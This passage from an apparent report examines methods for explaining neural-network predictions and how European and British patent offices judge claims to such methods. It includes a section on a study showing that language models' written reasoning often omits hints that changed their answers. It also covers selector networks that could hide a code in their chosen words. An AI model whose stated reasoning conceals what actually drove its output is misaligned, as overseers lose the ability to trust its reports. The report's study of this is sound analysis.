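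MIT News' *Making computers explain themselves* describes the precision figures as agreement with the human annotators. This is generous, because a selected word counts as correct anywhere in the right sentence, so "a" scores as well as "ruby" in a sentence about the beer's colour.

A reviewer's ratings of different aspects of a beer have an average correlation of 63.5 per cent, so a network can predict the rating for look quite well from praise of the smell. Lei and colleagues therefore trained on subsets of 80,000 to 90,000 reviews in which the ratings diverged more, and left out taste because its rating still followed the overall rating too closely. A company that trained the same system on all its reviews would probably get lower precision. As with the fictional hospital benefit, the training examples largely determine whether a network learns the intended reason.

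In a second test, the system had to find earlier questions on a computer help forum that resembled a new one. The score was mean average precision, which is high when similar questions come near the top of the list. The system scored 53.0 per cent using the full body of the question, 54.6 using selected passages that made up about 12 per cent of the words, and 60.0 using titles alone. Some of the selected passages were error messages, which rarely appear in titles but help a great deal in finding the same fault.

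Tao Lei told MIT News that doctors distrust machine learning partly because it offers no evidence. His group had also tried the method, in unpublished work, on thousands of pathology reports about breast biopsies. Neither the paper nor the news article mentions a patent application. But the paper has been part of the prior art since June 2016, so a later applicant can't claim the general idea of selecting words and predicting from them alone. (Some countries give inventors a limited time to file after their own publication.)

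### A code between the two networks

Unlike attributions, this design guarantees that the predictor used no words outside the rationale, because it received no others. But the selector received the whole text, and the rationale doesn't show why it picked those words. The selector may even have worked out the answer itself and encoded it in its choice of words.

Suppose a lender adapts the design to loan applications and lets the selector pass on only one of the two inputs. The value of one input is often not enough to decide an application. An applicant with credit use of 0.4 gets a loan if late payments are 0.05 but not if they are 0.3. Yet the two networks can reach perfect accuracy. The selector adds the inputs and passes on credit use if the sum is above 0.5, otherwise late payments. The predictor refuses everyone whose credit use it receives, whatever the figure, and approves the rest.

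An applicant at (0.1, 0.6) would then get the rationale "credit use: 0.1", even though the credit use was low and the late payments alone were enough for the refusal. The rationale correctly gives the only figure the predictor used, but it is badly misleading about how the system as a whole reached its decision.

The cost function for the beer reviews would even favour such a code. The selector could pick "the" for five stars, "a" for four, and so on with other common words. One isolated word adds a penalty of 0.0003 + 2 × 0.0006 = 0.0015, half that of the phrase about the colour, so the code would have a lower total cost if both led to the same prediction. The high precision suggests that nothing this crude happened in the published experiments, because stray common words would often have come from the wrong sentences. However, measuring precision would not reveal a code that used only words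 from the right sentence.

One check is to give the selected words to a separate predictor that never trained with the selector. This predictor would get little information from "the" but could still use "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Another check is to look at what the selector left out. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review of the field, lists three properties of a good rationale. It should be sufficient for the prediction and compact, which the cost function already rewards. It should also be comprehensive, meaning that the rest of the text doesn't contain enough information to make the correct prediction.

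The coded rationale for the applicant at (0.1, 0.6) fails this last requirement, since anyone who sees the unselected 0.6 can predict the refusal. The requirement also helps the applicant at (2, 1), because the two sufficient reasons for that refusal are comprehensive only when given together. However, it makes rationales longer. If a review praises the colour in three places, a comprehensive rationale has to include all three.

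### Repairs and successors

Later researchers mostly changed how the selector learns. *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018) kept the two networks but drew selections with a technique called the Gumbel trick, to make training faster and more stable. On average, its selector picked 21.4 words from reviews of 125.4 words for look, 17.6 of 126.3 for aroma and 13.0 of 133.5 for palate. The researchers used these rationales to train another system, because collecting rationales from people is expensive. Any code or shortcut in the selections would pass into that system.

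*Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (2019) describes a method that lets developers control how much text the selector picks. It uses a selection variable that can be exactly 0 or 1 but still allows an ordinary gradient. On the beer reviews, it had higher precision than the original method and picked the percentage of text that the researchers had specified. Its predictions were also more accurate when both methods picked little text, though the gap narrowed as they picked more. Both methods predicted less accurately than a network that was given the full text.

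A selector that produces one rationale mixes the evidence for a prediction with the evidence against it. MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, presented in 2019, describes a method that finds a separate rationale for each class. The lab calls it the first method to do this. A loan applicant could receive both the case for refusal and the case for approval, which comes closer to explaining why the system chose one outcome over the other. The applicant still wouldn't know how the system had weighed the two.

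More recent designs for tabular data build the rationale into the network's structure. In *Neural Reasoning Networks*, Carrow, Erwin and colleagues present an interpretable network from which a program automatically produces explanations in words. They cite fairness, safety and legal compliance as reasons for wanting such a network. FICO takes a similar approach, writing a phrase for each inner neuron. These designs have no separate selector between the inputs and the prediction, so a selector and a predictor cannot develop a code between them. The remaining risk is that the words describe an inner feature badly.

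### IBM's groups of inputs

IBM applied in August 2018 for the patent by Murali and colleagues on extracting rationales for individual customers, and obtained it in April 2022. The patent office classified it mainly under neural network design and also under marketing. Each group of inputs is called an expert, and a network measures the experts' contributions using what the abstract calls "a generic additive approach". The method then derives the importance of single features from the group's contribution.

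An additive model's output is the sum of a contribution from each group of inputs, so nobody has to decide how to divide it between the groups. Suppose a telephone company predicts whether a customer will leave. If the repairs expert contributes 0.5, the coverage expert 0.2 and the billing expert 0.1, the score is 0.8.

Even so, the shares need a reference point. If an engineer adds 0.45 to every customer's billing contribution and subtracts 0.45 from every repairs contribution, all the scores stay the same, but this customer's billing contribution becomes 0.55 and the repairs contribution 0.05. Comparing the customer's contributions with an average customer's removes the ambiguity, because the shift cancels out. Dividing a group's contribution among single features is harder. If the repairs expert is a network that combines waiting time with the number of visits, dividing its 0.5 between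 them raises the same problems as dividing the capped credit score.

A model that adds up a score for each group also cannot represent some true patterns. Suppose customers leave exactly when their repairs are slow and their bills are high, and all four combinations are equally common. The correct scores are 1 for customers with both problems and 0 for everyone else. The additive model with the smallest squared error gives 0.75 to customers with both, 0.25 to those with one, and −0.25 to those with neither. With a cut-off of 0.5, it still predicts correctly who will leave. But in this model slow repairs raise the score by 0.5 even for a customer with a low bill, who would have stayed however slow the repairs were.

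*Neural Additive Experts* (Xiong, Sinha and Zhang) addresses this trade-off. It treats the linear model as fully interpretable and proposes networks in which developers can control how far the contributions simply add up. A company could then let repairs and billing interact, but the explanation would have to mention both together.

### Explaining a second model

IBM's other document, the application by Verma and colleagues, describes a method that leaves the network unchanged and explains a surrogate model instead. The application classes neural networks as unexplainable, and decision trees, rule engines and linear regression as explainable. A decision tree reaches its output through a series of tests on the inputs, such as whether credit use is above 0.3, so the tests applied to a case can serve as the explanation for its output.

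The description gives the procedure in some detail:

1. A computer trains the network on labelled examples, such as recordings of screams, thuds and whispers.
2. It removes the original labels and has the network label the same examples again.
3. When someone asks why the network put an input in a certain category, the computer prepares a training set that records only whether the network chose that category or not.
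4. It trains a decision tree, or another simple model, on that set.
5. It compares the two models' outputs for the input in question and, if they match, returns an explanation taken from the simple model.

One example question is why the network classified a sound as a female voice and not a male one. The answer is that for sounds in a street, a dominant frequency above 150 Hz leads to "female" and a lower one to "male". This answers the contrastive question clearly, but the rule comes from the tree, and the network may have used something else that usually goes with a high frequency. In another example, someone asks why a sound is a beep and not a thud. The reply is that it closely resembles a sample labelled as a beep. The user can click to hear both and check the resemblance, but this doesn't show that the network relied on it.

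Relabelling the examples in step 2 is an improvement over training both models on the original labels, because the tree then learns about the network, including its mistakes, rather than about the world. The extra models that Bhujabal and colleagues train are riskier if they never learn from the network's outputs. For example, one of the two horse classifiers relied on the copyright tag, and an explanation of it would have been false of the other.

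Copying the network's outputs doesn't establish the reasons for them either. Suppose the lender trains two small decision trees on the credit network's decisions. One refuses anyone whose credit use is above 0.3, and the other refuses anyone whose late payments are above 0.2.

| Applicant | Network | Credit tree | Payments tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.1) | loan | loan | loan |
| (0.4, 0.3) | refusal | refusal | refusal |
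| (0.6, 0.3) | refusal | refusal | refusal |
| (2, 1) | refusal | refusal | refusal |
| (0.25, 0.3) | refusal | loan | refusal |
| (0.4, 0.15) | refusal | refusal | loan |

On the first four applicants, both trees match the network's decisions. The applicant at (0.4, 0.3) could therefore receive either "your credit use is above 0.3" or "your late payments are above 0.2", and both would pass the comparison in step 5. Neither reason is the network's rule, and both are bad advice, because the network still refuses an applicant who cuts credit use to 0.25 (fifth row) or late payments to 0.15 (sixth row).

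A larger tree can follow the network more closely. Suppose applicants are spread evenly over values from 0 to 0.5 for both inputs. A tree with the single test "late payments above 0.25" agrees with the network on 75 per cent of them. If the tree instead divides credit use into *n* equal bands and sets a separate limit on late payments in each, it disagrees with the network on 1/(4*n*) of applicants. Agreement of 99 per cent requires 25 bands and 49 tests. An applicant with credit use of 0.39 and late payments of 0.3 would learn that the lender refuses people whose credit use is between 0.38 and 0.40 and whose late payments are above 0.11. That explanation is accurate almost everywhere, but it does not show that the network only adds the two inputs and compares the sum with 0.5.

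A lender with a tree this accurate could also use it to make the decisions. The explanation would then be true because the tree made the decision, and the lender would give up very little by following Babic and Cohen's preference for simple models. A surrogate is most tempting when the tree agrees with the network less often, which is also when its explanations are least trustworthy.

IBM's claims cover less than its description. Claim 1 covers only training two models and answering a query about the first with an explanation of the second. It doesn't require the second model to learn from the network's labels, or require any comparison for the case in question. Claims 2 to 4 add the relabelling. Claims 5 and 6 add comparing the generated labels with the original ones and, where they differ, retraining the second model on the generated label. The retraining gives more weight to cases in which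 the network departs from its training data, which are a sensible place to look for bad reasons.

No claim requires disclosing that the explanation describes a model other than the network that made the decision. A lender could follow every claim and still send the applicant a letter that presents the explanation as the network's reason for refusing them.

### Reasons that a language model writes

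A language model, a network trained to continue text, can write a reason in ordinary sentences. Whether the reason comes before or after the answer matters a great deal.

If a lender asks a language model for a decision and then asks why, the model generates the reason after the decision, so the reason can't have influenced it. The model generates each new word from the text so far. After a refusal, that text includes the word "refused", which makes typical reasons for refusal likely, whatever in the application led to the decision. The stated reason may be true, since the model can still draw on the application, but the procedure doesn't require it to be. The explanation resembles the loan officers' letters about employment history described at the beginning of this report.

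If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the reasoning can affect the answer, because the model generates the answer as a continuation of that reasoning. This is an advantage over an explanation written afterwards, but the link is weaker than in Lei and colleagues' system, where the predictor received only the selected words. A language model still has the whole application as input when it answers, so a detail that its reasoning never mentions can decide the result.

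Researchers can test for such omissions by changing the input:

1. They run the model on a set of cases and record its answers.
2. They change one detail in each case, choosing a detail that favours a particular answer, and run the model again.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switched to the favoured answer.
4. They count how many of the written explanations mention the detail.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), researchers at Anthropic, ran a test of this kind in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Newer models have since replaced both, so the exact rates are out of date,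 but the experiment shows that the reasoning a model writes before its answer can leave out what changed that answer.

A hint of this kind differs from an ordinary input. A lender's model might mention late payments much more reliably than a hint, because late payments usually come up in letters about loans. It might also be especially likely to leave out an improper reason, such as the applicant's name, because few lenders would admit to one in the letters it was trained on. Anyone who relies on written reasons to detect discrimination should therefore test the details that a lender isn't supposed to use.

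The count of switched decisions must also allow for chance, because language models usually involve randomness and can change their answers when the input stays the same. Suppose 100 of 1,000 decisions switch after the researchers alter a detail, but 20 of 1,000 would have switched in the same direction on a second run anyway. Only about 80 of the switches are due to the detail. If 40 explanations mention it, the rate is 40 per cent of all the switches but could be as high as 50 per cent of those the detail caused.

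A high rate can also be misleading. A model that listed every line of the application in every letter would always mention the decisive detail, but the applicant would not learn which line mattered. Researchers therefore also need the opposite test, changing a detail that the explanation cites and checking whether the answer ever changes. If a letter gives a short employment history as the reason for refusal, but the model still refuses the applicant when the history is changed to twenty years in the same job, the letter is unfaithful even though it omitted nothing.

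### What the claims ask of the words

Patent drafters have claimed written explanations without such tests. *Machine Learning Traceback-Enabled Decision Rationales as Models for Explainability*, by Sonderegger, Liu and colleagues, describes techniques that answer queries about the outcome of one or more decisions guided by machine learning. Like IBM's surrogate method, the techniques start when somebody asks. This suits an applicant who wants to contest a refusal better than a score the lender calculates for every file.

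The claim to "generating a sentence", which Patent Forecast lists, specifies more clearly where the words come from. Before the steps already examined, a computer trains the sentence-writing network on impact scores paired with "pre-determined sentences describing the model's behavior". This step is the closest the claim comes to requiring true sentences. If someone wrote each training sentence from its scores, the network can learn to express scores in words.

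The requirement applies only to the training sentences. Suppose the lender's staff wrote sentences for a thousand refused applicants, each of whom had at least one input with a positive score. The applicant at (2, 1) has removal scores of (0, 0), a pattern absent from the writing network's training data. The network may well produce "Your credit use was the main factor", because sentences like that were common in training. A fixed template that names the input with the largest score would be easier to check and could include a special sentence for ties. The trained network produces more varied sentences but adds a source of error.

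A United States application that Prosecution Insights tracks has an amended claim to explaining a language model's output without having the model write its own reason. A computer repeatedly alters one portion of the input, records how far the model's output changes each time, and combines the differences into an importance score. It then explains the original output "using the portion" with the highest score. This claim ties the rationale to the model's behaviour much more closely than the claim to a generated sentence does, because the explanation consists of words from the input and the score comes from running the model. The examiner objected that earlier work had already described removing portions of an input.

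The method can fail when a file repeats information. If a loan file mentions the same late payment in a summary and in a table, altering either passage alone may leave the output unchanged, so both get low scores. A trivial passage could then score highest and become the explanation. Altering both passages together would reveal their importance, but the number of combinations to test grows quickly with the length of the file.

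The last step of the claim trains another neural network on the portions and their importance scores. That network can presumably estimate later scores without the repeated runs, which saves a good deal of computing. But its estimates approximate the measured scores, as IBM's tree approximates its network, and the quoted steps don't include checking an estimate against the language model itself.

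## How European and British offices judge claims to explain a prediction

The European Patent Office (EPO) may refuse to patent a way of explaining predictions even if it is new, ingenious and faithful. Article 52 of the European Patent Convention reserves patents for inventions "in all fields of technology", then lists things that don't count as inventions, including mathematical methods, computer programs and presentations of information. An explanation usually involves all three, since a formula divides up the score, a program runs the formula and a letter presents the result. But the Convention excludes them only "as such", and most of the argument is about what that phrase still allows to be patented.

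### The hardware test and the filter

The EPO's highest tribunal, the Enlarged Board of Appeal, approved the current test in G 1/19, a case about computer simulations of pedestrians. The UK Supreme Court quotes the main passages in its February 2026 judgment in *Emotional Perception AI Ltd v Comptroller General of Patents*. Lawyers call the test the two-hurdle approach, although the Enlarged Board counted three steps:

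1. The examiner checks whether the claim uses any hardware. An ordinary computer is enough, and it doesn't matter that computers are old.
2. The examiner goes through the features of the claim and keeps those that help to solve a technical problem, judged in the context of the whole invention.
3. The examiner compares the claim with earlier work and asks whether the features that passed the filter involve an inventive step.

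Almost any competent drafter can pass the hardware test by mentioning a computer, so the filter decides most cases. It comes from *Comvik*, a 2002 decision about claims that mix technical and non-technical features. The examiner counts a formula if it works with the rest of the claim to solve a technical problem, and disregards equipment that has no technical function in the invention.

Under *Comvik*, the examiner can also include a non-technical aim in the problem as a requirement the engineer has to meet. Suppose a bank's lawyers decide that every refused applicant must be told which two factors counted most. The examiner can treat this rule as part of the engineer's instructions. The inventor then gets no credit for thinking of the rule, however new it was, and has to show that the technical means of carrying it out weren't obvious.

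The lender's method of explaining refusals would probably do badly. The earlier four-step claim, for example, ends with a computer displaying whichever input has the larger share of the refusal score.

| Feature | What it is by itself | What it does in this claim |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and screen | Equipment | Runs the program and shows the result |
| Refusal score | Mathematics | Assesses a person's credit |
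| Shares | Mathematics | Explain the assessment |
| Display of the larger share | Presentation of information | Informs a loan officer |

Only the computer and screen would probably pass the filter, and both were already well known. Working out how to divide a score fairly between two inputs was mathematical work that served a business purpose, even if the inventor thought hard about it.

The same arithmetic could count as a technical contribution in a factory. Let *x*₁ be a bearing's excess temperature and *x*₂ its excess vibration, and suppose a computer stops the machine when *f* = min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂) exceeds 0.5. The computer also calculates each reading's share of the score, and it turns on a cooling fan if temperature has the larger share or slows the machine if vibration does. Because the shares are used to control a machine, they help to solve a technical problem.

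The shares may not solve the problem well. At (2, 1), integrated gradients assign 2/3 of the score to temperature, so the fan comes on. Even if the fan brings the excess temperature down to zero, *f*(0, 1) is still 1 and the machine stops. An examiner could reasonably doubt that this method prevents stoppages. Once the claim has a technical purpose, the office has a reason to ask whether the shares serve that purpose, which it would hardly need to ask about the loan claim.

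### Mitsubishi's sparsely connected network

The EPO Boards of Appeal's *T 0702/20* (2022) applied the test to a network with no stated task. A standard network connects every neuron in one layer to every neuron in the next. This takes a lot of computing and can lead to overfitting, in which a network learns its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. Mitsubishi Electric wanted fewer connections and used an error-correcting code to choose them before training.

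An error-correcting code adds check digits to a message so that the receiver can repair damage. Its parity-check matrix is a table showing which digits go into which check, and the matrix is sparse if most of its entries are zero. Mitsubishi used the pattern of a sparse parity-check matrix to decide which neurons to connect. Its first claim covered a "neural network apparatus" on a computer, with one unit that learned the weights and a processor that used the trained network "to solve a classification problem or a regression problem". The claim didn't specify what the data represented. Mitsubishi and the examiners agreed that the claim differed from a 1994 paper only in its use of the matrix.

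The claim passed the hardware test because it involved a computer. The board assumed for the sake of argument that the pattern of connections was new and not obvious, but such a pattern only defines a class of mathematical functions. It could count towards inventive step only if it solved a technical problem, and Mitsubishi proposed more than one such problem.

Mitsubishi's most concrete argument was that the network needed less storage and computing than a fully connected one. The board agreed, but pointed out that the network also learned differently. A network with one neuron needs the least storage of all but can't learn any complicated relationship. A saving is therefore a technical effect only if the smaller network can still perform its task, and Mitsubishi hadn't shown for which tasks that was true.

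Mitsubishi also argued that neural networks are artificial brains, which solve the technical problem of automating human work. It cited programmers' inability to understand the weights, which the board attributed to complexity alone. Being complicated doesn't make something work like a brain, and Mitsubishi's patent claim didn't require a complicated network. The claim also didn't name a task, so it couldn't solve the problem of automating one.

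A calculation can also be technical if people will necessarily put its output to a technical use. The board considered this possibility although Mitsubishi hadn't raised it, and observed that the claimed network might be used to forecast the stock market. It contrasted this with encryption, which makes a system more secure by keeping messages from anyone without the key.

The board dismissed the appeal for lack of inventive step. A second version of the claim, limited to a microcomputer, also failed. The board added that neural networks can solve technical problems, but in most cases the applicant has to specify the training data and the task.

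The board wasn't asked whether making a network easier to understand is technical, but its reasoning creates a difficulty for a drafter who presents opacity itself as the technical problem. If training fixes every weight, and people find the network opaque only because it is too large to take in, then a rationale compensates for the reader's limits. Debugging tools do the same and are useful engineering, but the technical problem they address is finding a fault. A drafter whose invention does this would do well to put it in the claim.

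### Is an explanation a technical effect?

No EPO Board of Appeal appears to have ruled on whether explaining a network's prediction is a technical effect. The answer has to be inferred from decisions about other kinds of software, and a future board could disagree. The Guidelines for Examination, which EPO examiners follow, only partly help an inventor. Their section *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* treats models such as neural networks as mathematical in themselves. The April 2025 edition puts more emphasis on the point that using a computer gets a claim past the exclusions, according to Boult's *Updates to EPO guidelines relating to artificial intelligence*. That point concerns the hardware test, but an explanation is more likely to fail at the filter, where examiners disregard features that make no technical contribution when they assess inventive step.

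The granted European patent on relevance scores shows that the office doesn't refuse every claim of this kind. But the examiner's decision to grant it doesn't bind the boards, and it isn't a ruling that explanations in general are technical.

The case for a technical effect is strongest when someone will use the explanation to change a physical object. The EPO's *Patentable inventions*, part of the office's digest of its case law, summarises T 0799/24, a decision about a computer that worked out where to add welds to a car body, given the forces on it during driving, and displayed the results. The board accepted that selecting the welds counted towards a technical effect, because the claim described them as points "to be added" to the car body and so implied a technical use. It accepted this even though a designer might just look at the display and choose the body that moved least, which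 would be a mental exercise. The board also checked that the computer model reflected a real car body accurately enough.

A drafter could try the same approach with a network that predicts pump failures. A claim to "displaying the sensor with the highest relevance score" only gives a person information. A claim to identifying a valve "to be replaced" at least links the result to repairing the pump, though a board might want more than those three words. Including the replacement as a step would improve the chance of getting the patent but would cover fewer competitors, since a company that sold only the diagnostic software wouldn't replace any valves itself.

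A claim to finding faults in a network is a harder case. The heat maps of the horse pictures led researchers to a copyright tag, and the same method could show that a network for inspecting turbine blades relies on the photographer's label instead of the cracks. If the claim ends with a heat map, an examiner can object that the rest depends on the engineer's judgement. The inventor would be in a stronger position if the computer also removed the label from the training pictures and retrained the network, since anyone could then test whether it found more cracks in pictures without the label.

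Medical predictions fall somewhere in between, and the boards have treated them inconsistently. Mondaq's *Review of EPO software decisions in 2024* describes two decisions. The Guidelines give a system that automatically makes a diagnosis from physiological measurements as an example of a technical effect, but the board in T 1741/22 called this example "clearly erroneous". In T 1423/22, another board accepted a calculation that multiplied two measurements and compared the result with standard values, because it estimated how well the kidneys were working. If a diagnosis doesn't count as a technical effect, a heat map that explains it probably doesn't either. Under the approach in T 1423/22, a rationale that helped to correct a bad estimate might count.

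The case against patenting such explanations is strongest for loans. According to legaland.tech's *Semi-automatic answering/3M INNOVATIVE PROPERTIES*, the applicant in T 0755/18 claimed a way of using machine learning to make automatically generated billing codes more accurate. The board regarded the codes as administrative data. It held that if neither the output nor its accuracy contributes to a technical effect, improving the machine to produce a more accurate output isn't a technical effect either. A credit refusal looks very similar to a billing code in this respect. A more faithful explanation of the refusal would be a more accurate statement about a non-technical output, so faithfulness, the quality the applicant most needs, might not count as a technical effect.

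Legal compliance doesn't help an applicant much. A lender's duty to send reasons is a non-technical requirement, so under *Comvik* the examiner can include it in the problem the engineer is given to solve. Equifax could answer that its monotone training is the engineer's solution and not part of the requirement, but it would still have to show that training a network to rank borrowers in a more orderly way is something other than mathematics applied to lending.

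Trust is usually a poor argument as well, since a person can trust a bad explanation. But a user's state of mind can matter. In T 0505/18, a case about a device in a car, the EPO accepted that hiding advertisements near road junctions had a technical effect, because a less distracted driver operates the vehicle more safely. An inventor could similarly argue that explaining an alarm makes a machine operator more likely to trust it and respond, which protects the machine from damage. The inventor would need evidence that the explanation makes operators respond to true alarms without also making them respond to false ones.

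### Emotional Perception and the new British test

British examiners had used a different test since *Aerotel*, a 2006 Court of Appeal decision. They interpreted the claim, identified what the inventor had contributed to human knowledge, asked whether that contribution lay wholly in an excluded field, and checked that it was technical. The EPO's boards objected that this test confused whether there is an invention at all, which Article 52 requires examiners to decide first, with what the inventor contributed, which they can judge only by knowing the earlier work.

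The case that ended *Aerotel* was about recommending songs and other media. The UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026) describes the commercial purpose as finding a file that creates a similar emotional response to one the user already likes. Emotional Perception trained its network on pairs of files. For each pair, it had one distance based on descriptions of the files in words and another based on the files' measurable properties. Training adjusted the weights until the network placed the files about as far apart as their descriptions were. The network could then place a new song near others that people would describe similarly.

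The UK Intellectual Property Office (UKIPO) refused the application because it claimed a computer program. The High Court disagreed, partly because no human had written the instructions that a trained network follows. The Court of Appeal restored the refusal in 2024, and on 11 February 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the company's appeal.

The UK Supreme Court ruled for Emotional Perception but rejected its main argument about what a neural network is. The court held that a neural network is a program for a computer, because its weights, its connections and the functions in its neurons together instruct a machine to manipulate data in a particular way. It agreed with the EPO board in the Mitsubishi case that it doesn't matter whether a programmer can understand the weights. But it replaced *Aerotel* with the hardware test, reasoning that British courts should follow the Enlarged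 Board's reading of the Convention unless convinced that it is wrong. Under that test, Emotional Perception's claims weren't to a program "as such", because they mentioned a database, a communications network and a user's device.

The court sent the company's application back to UKIPO to apply the filter, which nobody in Britain had applied before, and to assess novelty and inventive step. By July 2026, according to CMS's *UK patent practice note about search and examination*, an examiner had assessed inventive step in two ways, filtering the features either before or after looking at the earlier work. Both led to the same conclusion, and a hearing was still to come.

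UKIPO's *Search and Examination of UK Patent Applications under the Patents Act 1977* (2026) contains the guidance that examiners now follow. They may only object that a claim isn't an invention if the claim involves no technical means. They then go through the claim feature by feature and keep each feature that contributes to the technical solution of a technical problem, whether or not it would look technical in isolation. Examiners who had already objected under *Aerotel* must consider the matter afresh when the applicant responds.

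Britain has adopted only part of the European method. The Supreme Court left out the rule that lets an examiner put a non-technical aim into the problem, because that rule belongs to the EPO's own way of assessing inventive step. British examiners still use the *Pozzoli* method, in which they identify the skilled person and the inventive concept, list the differences from earlier work and ask whether those differences were obvious. This probably changes little for the lender's claim. The idea of telling refused applicants the reason would be removed at the filter instead of becoming part of the engineer's instructions, but it would not count towards inventive step under either method.

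### Sophos and the explained command

The British decision that comes closest to ruling on explanations is UKIPO's *BL O/0057/25* (2025), which refused the security company Sophos a patent. Security analysts often have to decide whether a command typed into a computer is malicious, and even experienced analysts may not understand the command. Sophos wanted a machine learning model to describe it in ordinary language.

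Its method contained a check on the description:

1. The model receives the same command several times and writes several descriptions.
2. The model turns each description back into a command.
3. The computer measures how similar each of these check commands is to the original.
4. It displays the description that led to the closest match.

Suppose the original command deletes log files older than 30 days. Given the description "deletes old log files", the model might produce a command with a limit of 7 days. Given "deletes log files older than 30 days", it would probably reproduce the original, so the computer would display that description. The check isn't perfect, because a description that merely repeated the command would get a perfect score without helping the reader. But it is a more serious attempt to measure accuracy than those in most of the explanation claims discussed so far.

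The hearing officer, Steven Evans, accepted that the method improved accuracy and that this would help a less skilled user, but he refused the application. He considered Sophos's method a translation tool that made up for users' lack of training or knowledge, which he did not regard as a technical problem.

Sophos argued that analysts who understand commands make systems more secure. The examiner said that a computer is exactly as secure after the translation as before, and Evans added that the claims weren't limited to security or to anything a user might do after reading the description. An automatic step that blocked malicious commands would have answered part of this objection, though Sophos would also have needed a way to tell which commands were malicious.

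Sophos also argued that its invention helped users understand the computer's inner workings. Evans rejected this because a sufficiently skilled person could learn everything in the description from the command itself. He called the description a tool for filling a gap in the user's understanding "rather than a probe" of what goes on inside the computer.

An inventor with a good attribution method could rely on that distinction. Even a skilled person can't read a lender's network and see why it refused somebody. Removing an input and running the network again produces a measurement that nobody had before, which seems much more like a probe. UKIPO could answer, following the Mitsubishi board, that the weights already determine the result and the program only does a long calculation for people who can't do it themselves. Even a real probe also needs a technical use, and a measurement reported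 in a letter to a loan applicant still serves to inform the applicant.

In January 2025, Evans applied *Aerotel* and refused the application as a computer program as such. GJE's *Digest of 2025 UKIPO decisions on the patentability of computer implemented inventions* covers hearings for ten applicants, all of whom lost. The ground Evans relied on is no longer available, because Sophos's claim mentions a memory and hardware processors. But his finding that better understanding isn't a technical effect could easily reappear at the filter. UKIPO hadn't yet searched for earlier work, so nobody knows whether the method was obvious.

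### A gauge that doesn't flicker

One of the first detailed decisions under the new test was more generous. Lewis Silkin's *Charting a New Course for Computer-Implemented Inventions* (2026) describes an application by FLIR, which makes marine sensors, for a dial on a ship's navigation display. The screen shows only the segment of the dial around the current reading, such as the wind angle. When the reading moves far enough, the screen changes to another segment. A delay stops it from switching back and forth when the reading hovers near the edge.

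The examiner discarded nearly all of these features as presentation of information, but the hearing officer restored most of them. Choosing a segment according to a sensor's reading connected the display to the physical world, and the delay prevented flicker that could distract someone steering a vessel. On distraction, the officer relied on the EPO's decision about advertisements near road junctions. Only three features were excluded, among them an attractive panning effect. The officer sent FLIR's application back for an assessment of inventive step, so the company does not have its patent yet.

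The decision makes some displayed explanations look more promising in Britain than the refusal in Sophos suggests. A ship's network might predict engine failure from ten sensors and show the captain which sensor contributed most to the prediction. Like FLIR's dial, this display would depend on live readings and help someone operate a vessel safely. The loan officer's display does neither, although the same formula might produce both displays. The ship's display still differs from FLIR's dial, which shows a measured wind angle, because a sensor's contribution is an interpretation of the network. If the display identifies the wrong sensor, it will distract the captain more than a flickering dial would.

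### Telling others how to train the network

An invention that passes the filter can still fail because the inventor hasn't explained how to carry it out. Hagel's *T 0161/18 brings to the fore the requirement of disclosing training data* discusses an EPO decision of May 2020 on a method of determining how much blood the heart pumps. The method used a neural network to convert a blood pressure curve measured at the periphery of the body, such as the arm, into the pressure near the heart. The applicant had said that the training data should cover a wide range of patients, but hadn't disclosed suitable data. The board refused the application for insufficient disclosure and also upheld the earlier refusal for lack of inventive step.

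The result was similar in T 1669/21, which concerned a model for assessing the condition of the heat-resistant lining in a vessel for molten metal. The patent did not give enough detail about which data to use and how to build the model. Since March 2024, the Guidelines have also stated that an applicant may have to give specific details of the training data, according to JD Supra.

How much the disclosure of training data matters depends on the explanation method. Layer-wise relevance propagation needs no training of its own, so a skilled engineer who has the formulas and settings can apply it to somebody else's network. But a selector that picks words from a text has to learn what to pick, and a network that turns impact scores into sentences also needs training. An inventor who claims either of these should probably describe the training pairs, including awkward ones such as an applicant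 whose scores are all zero. Inventors therefore have less room than they may expect to patent such a method while keeping its training data secret.

### Evidence that a rationale is faithful

If a claim requires a faithful explanation, a skilled reader must be able to produce one from the patent, or the disclosure is insufficient. If the claim covers only a calculation, but the inventor relies on faithful results to show an inventive step, those results must be credible for everything the claim covers. An inventor who neither claims faithfulness nor relies on it can avoid the subject, which may be one reason why the claims examined so far contain so few tests of it.

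The Enlarged Board's decision G 2/21 sets the conditions for relying on an alleged effect. According to Mondaq's *Plausibility and AI*, an applicant may use data published after the filing date, provided the data support an effect consistent with the application as filed. Boards have since applied this rule in several cases, and the EPO has also examined the support for inventive step in a software case.

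Nobody seems to have specified what data would make faithfulness credible, but the rules on technical effects and the known weaknesses of the methods suggest that the data should come from the technical task in the claim, and from cases where the true cause is known. Suppose an inventor claims a way of tracing a pump alarm to one of ten sensors. Engineers could deliberately create 200 faults, each affecting a known sensor, so that guessing would be right about 20 times. If the new method identifies the right sensor in 170 cases and the best earlier method does so in 150, the inventor has evidence that accuracy has improved from 75 to 85 per cent.

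The test set should include faults in which either of two readings alone would have set off the alarm, as in the example of the applicant at (2, 1), because the methods disagree most about those. It would also help to calculate the scores for two networks that give the same outputs but have different structures, and to run the randomisation test, which scrambles the weights. Asking engineers whether they like the explanations would be much easier, but it would measure how plausible the explanations seem.

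A claim covering every neural network would need experiments on several kinds of network and task, because results from one type of pump would not make it credible that the method works that broadly. The inventor doesn't have to finish all the experiments before filing, but the application should state that the scores identify the faulty sensor, and preferably include at least one experiment that shows it. If the only benefit it states is that users will find the predictions easier to trust, the pump results would be evidence of a different effect, and an examiner would have good grounds for disregarding them.

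## How the United States office judges claims to explain a prediction

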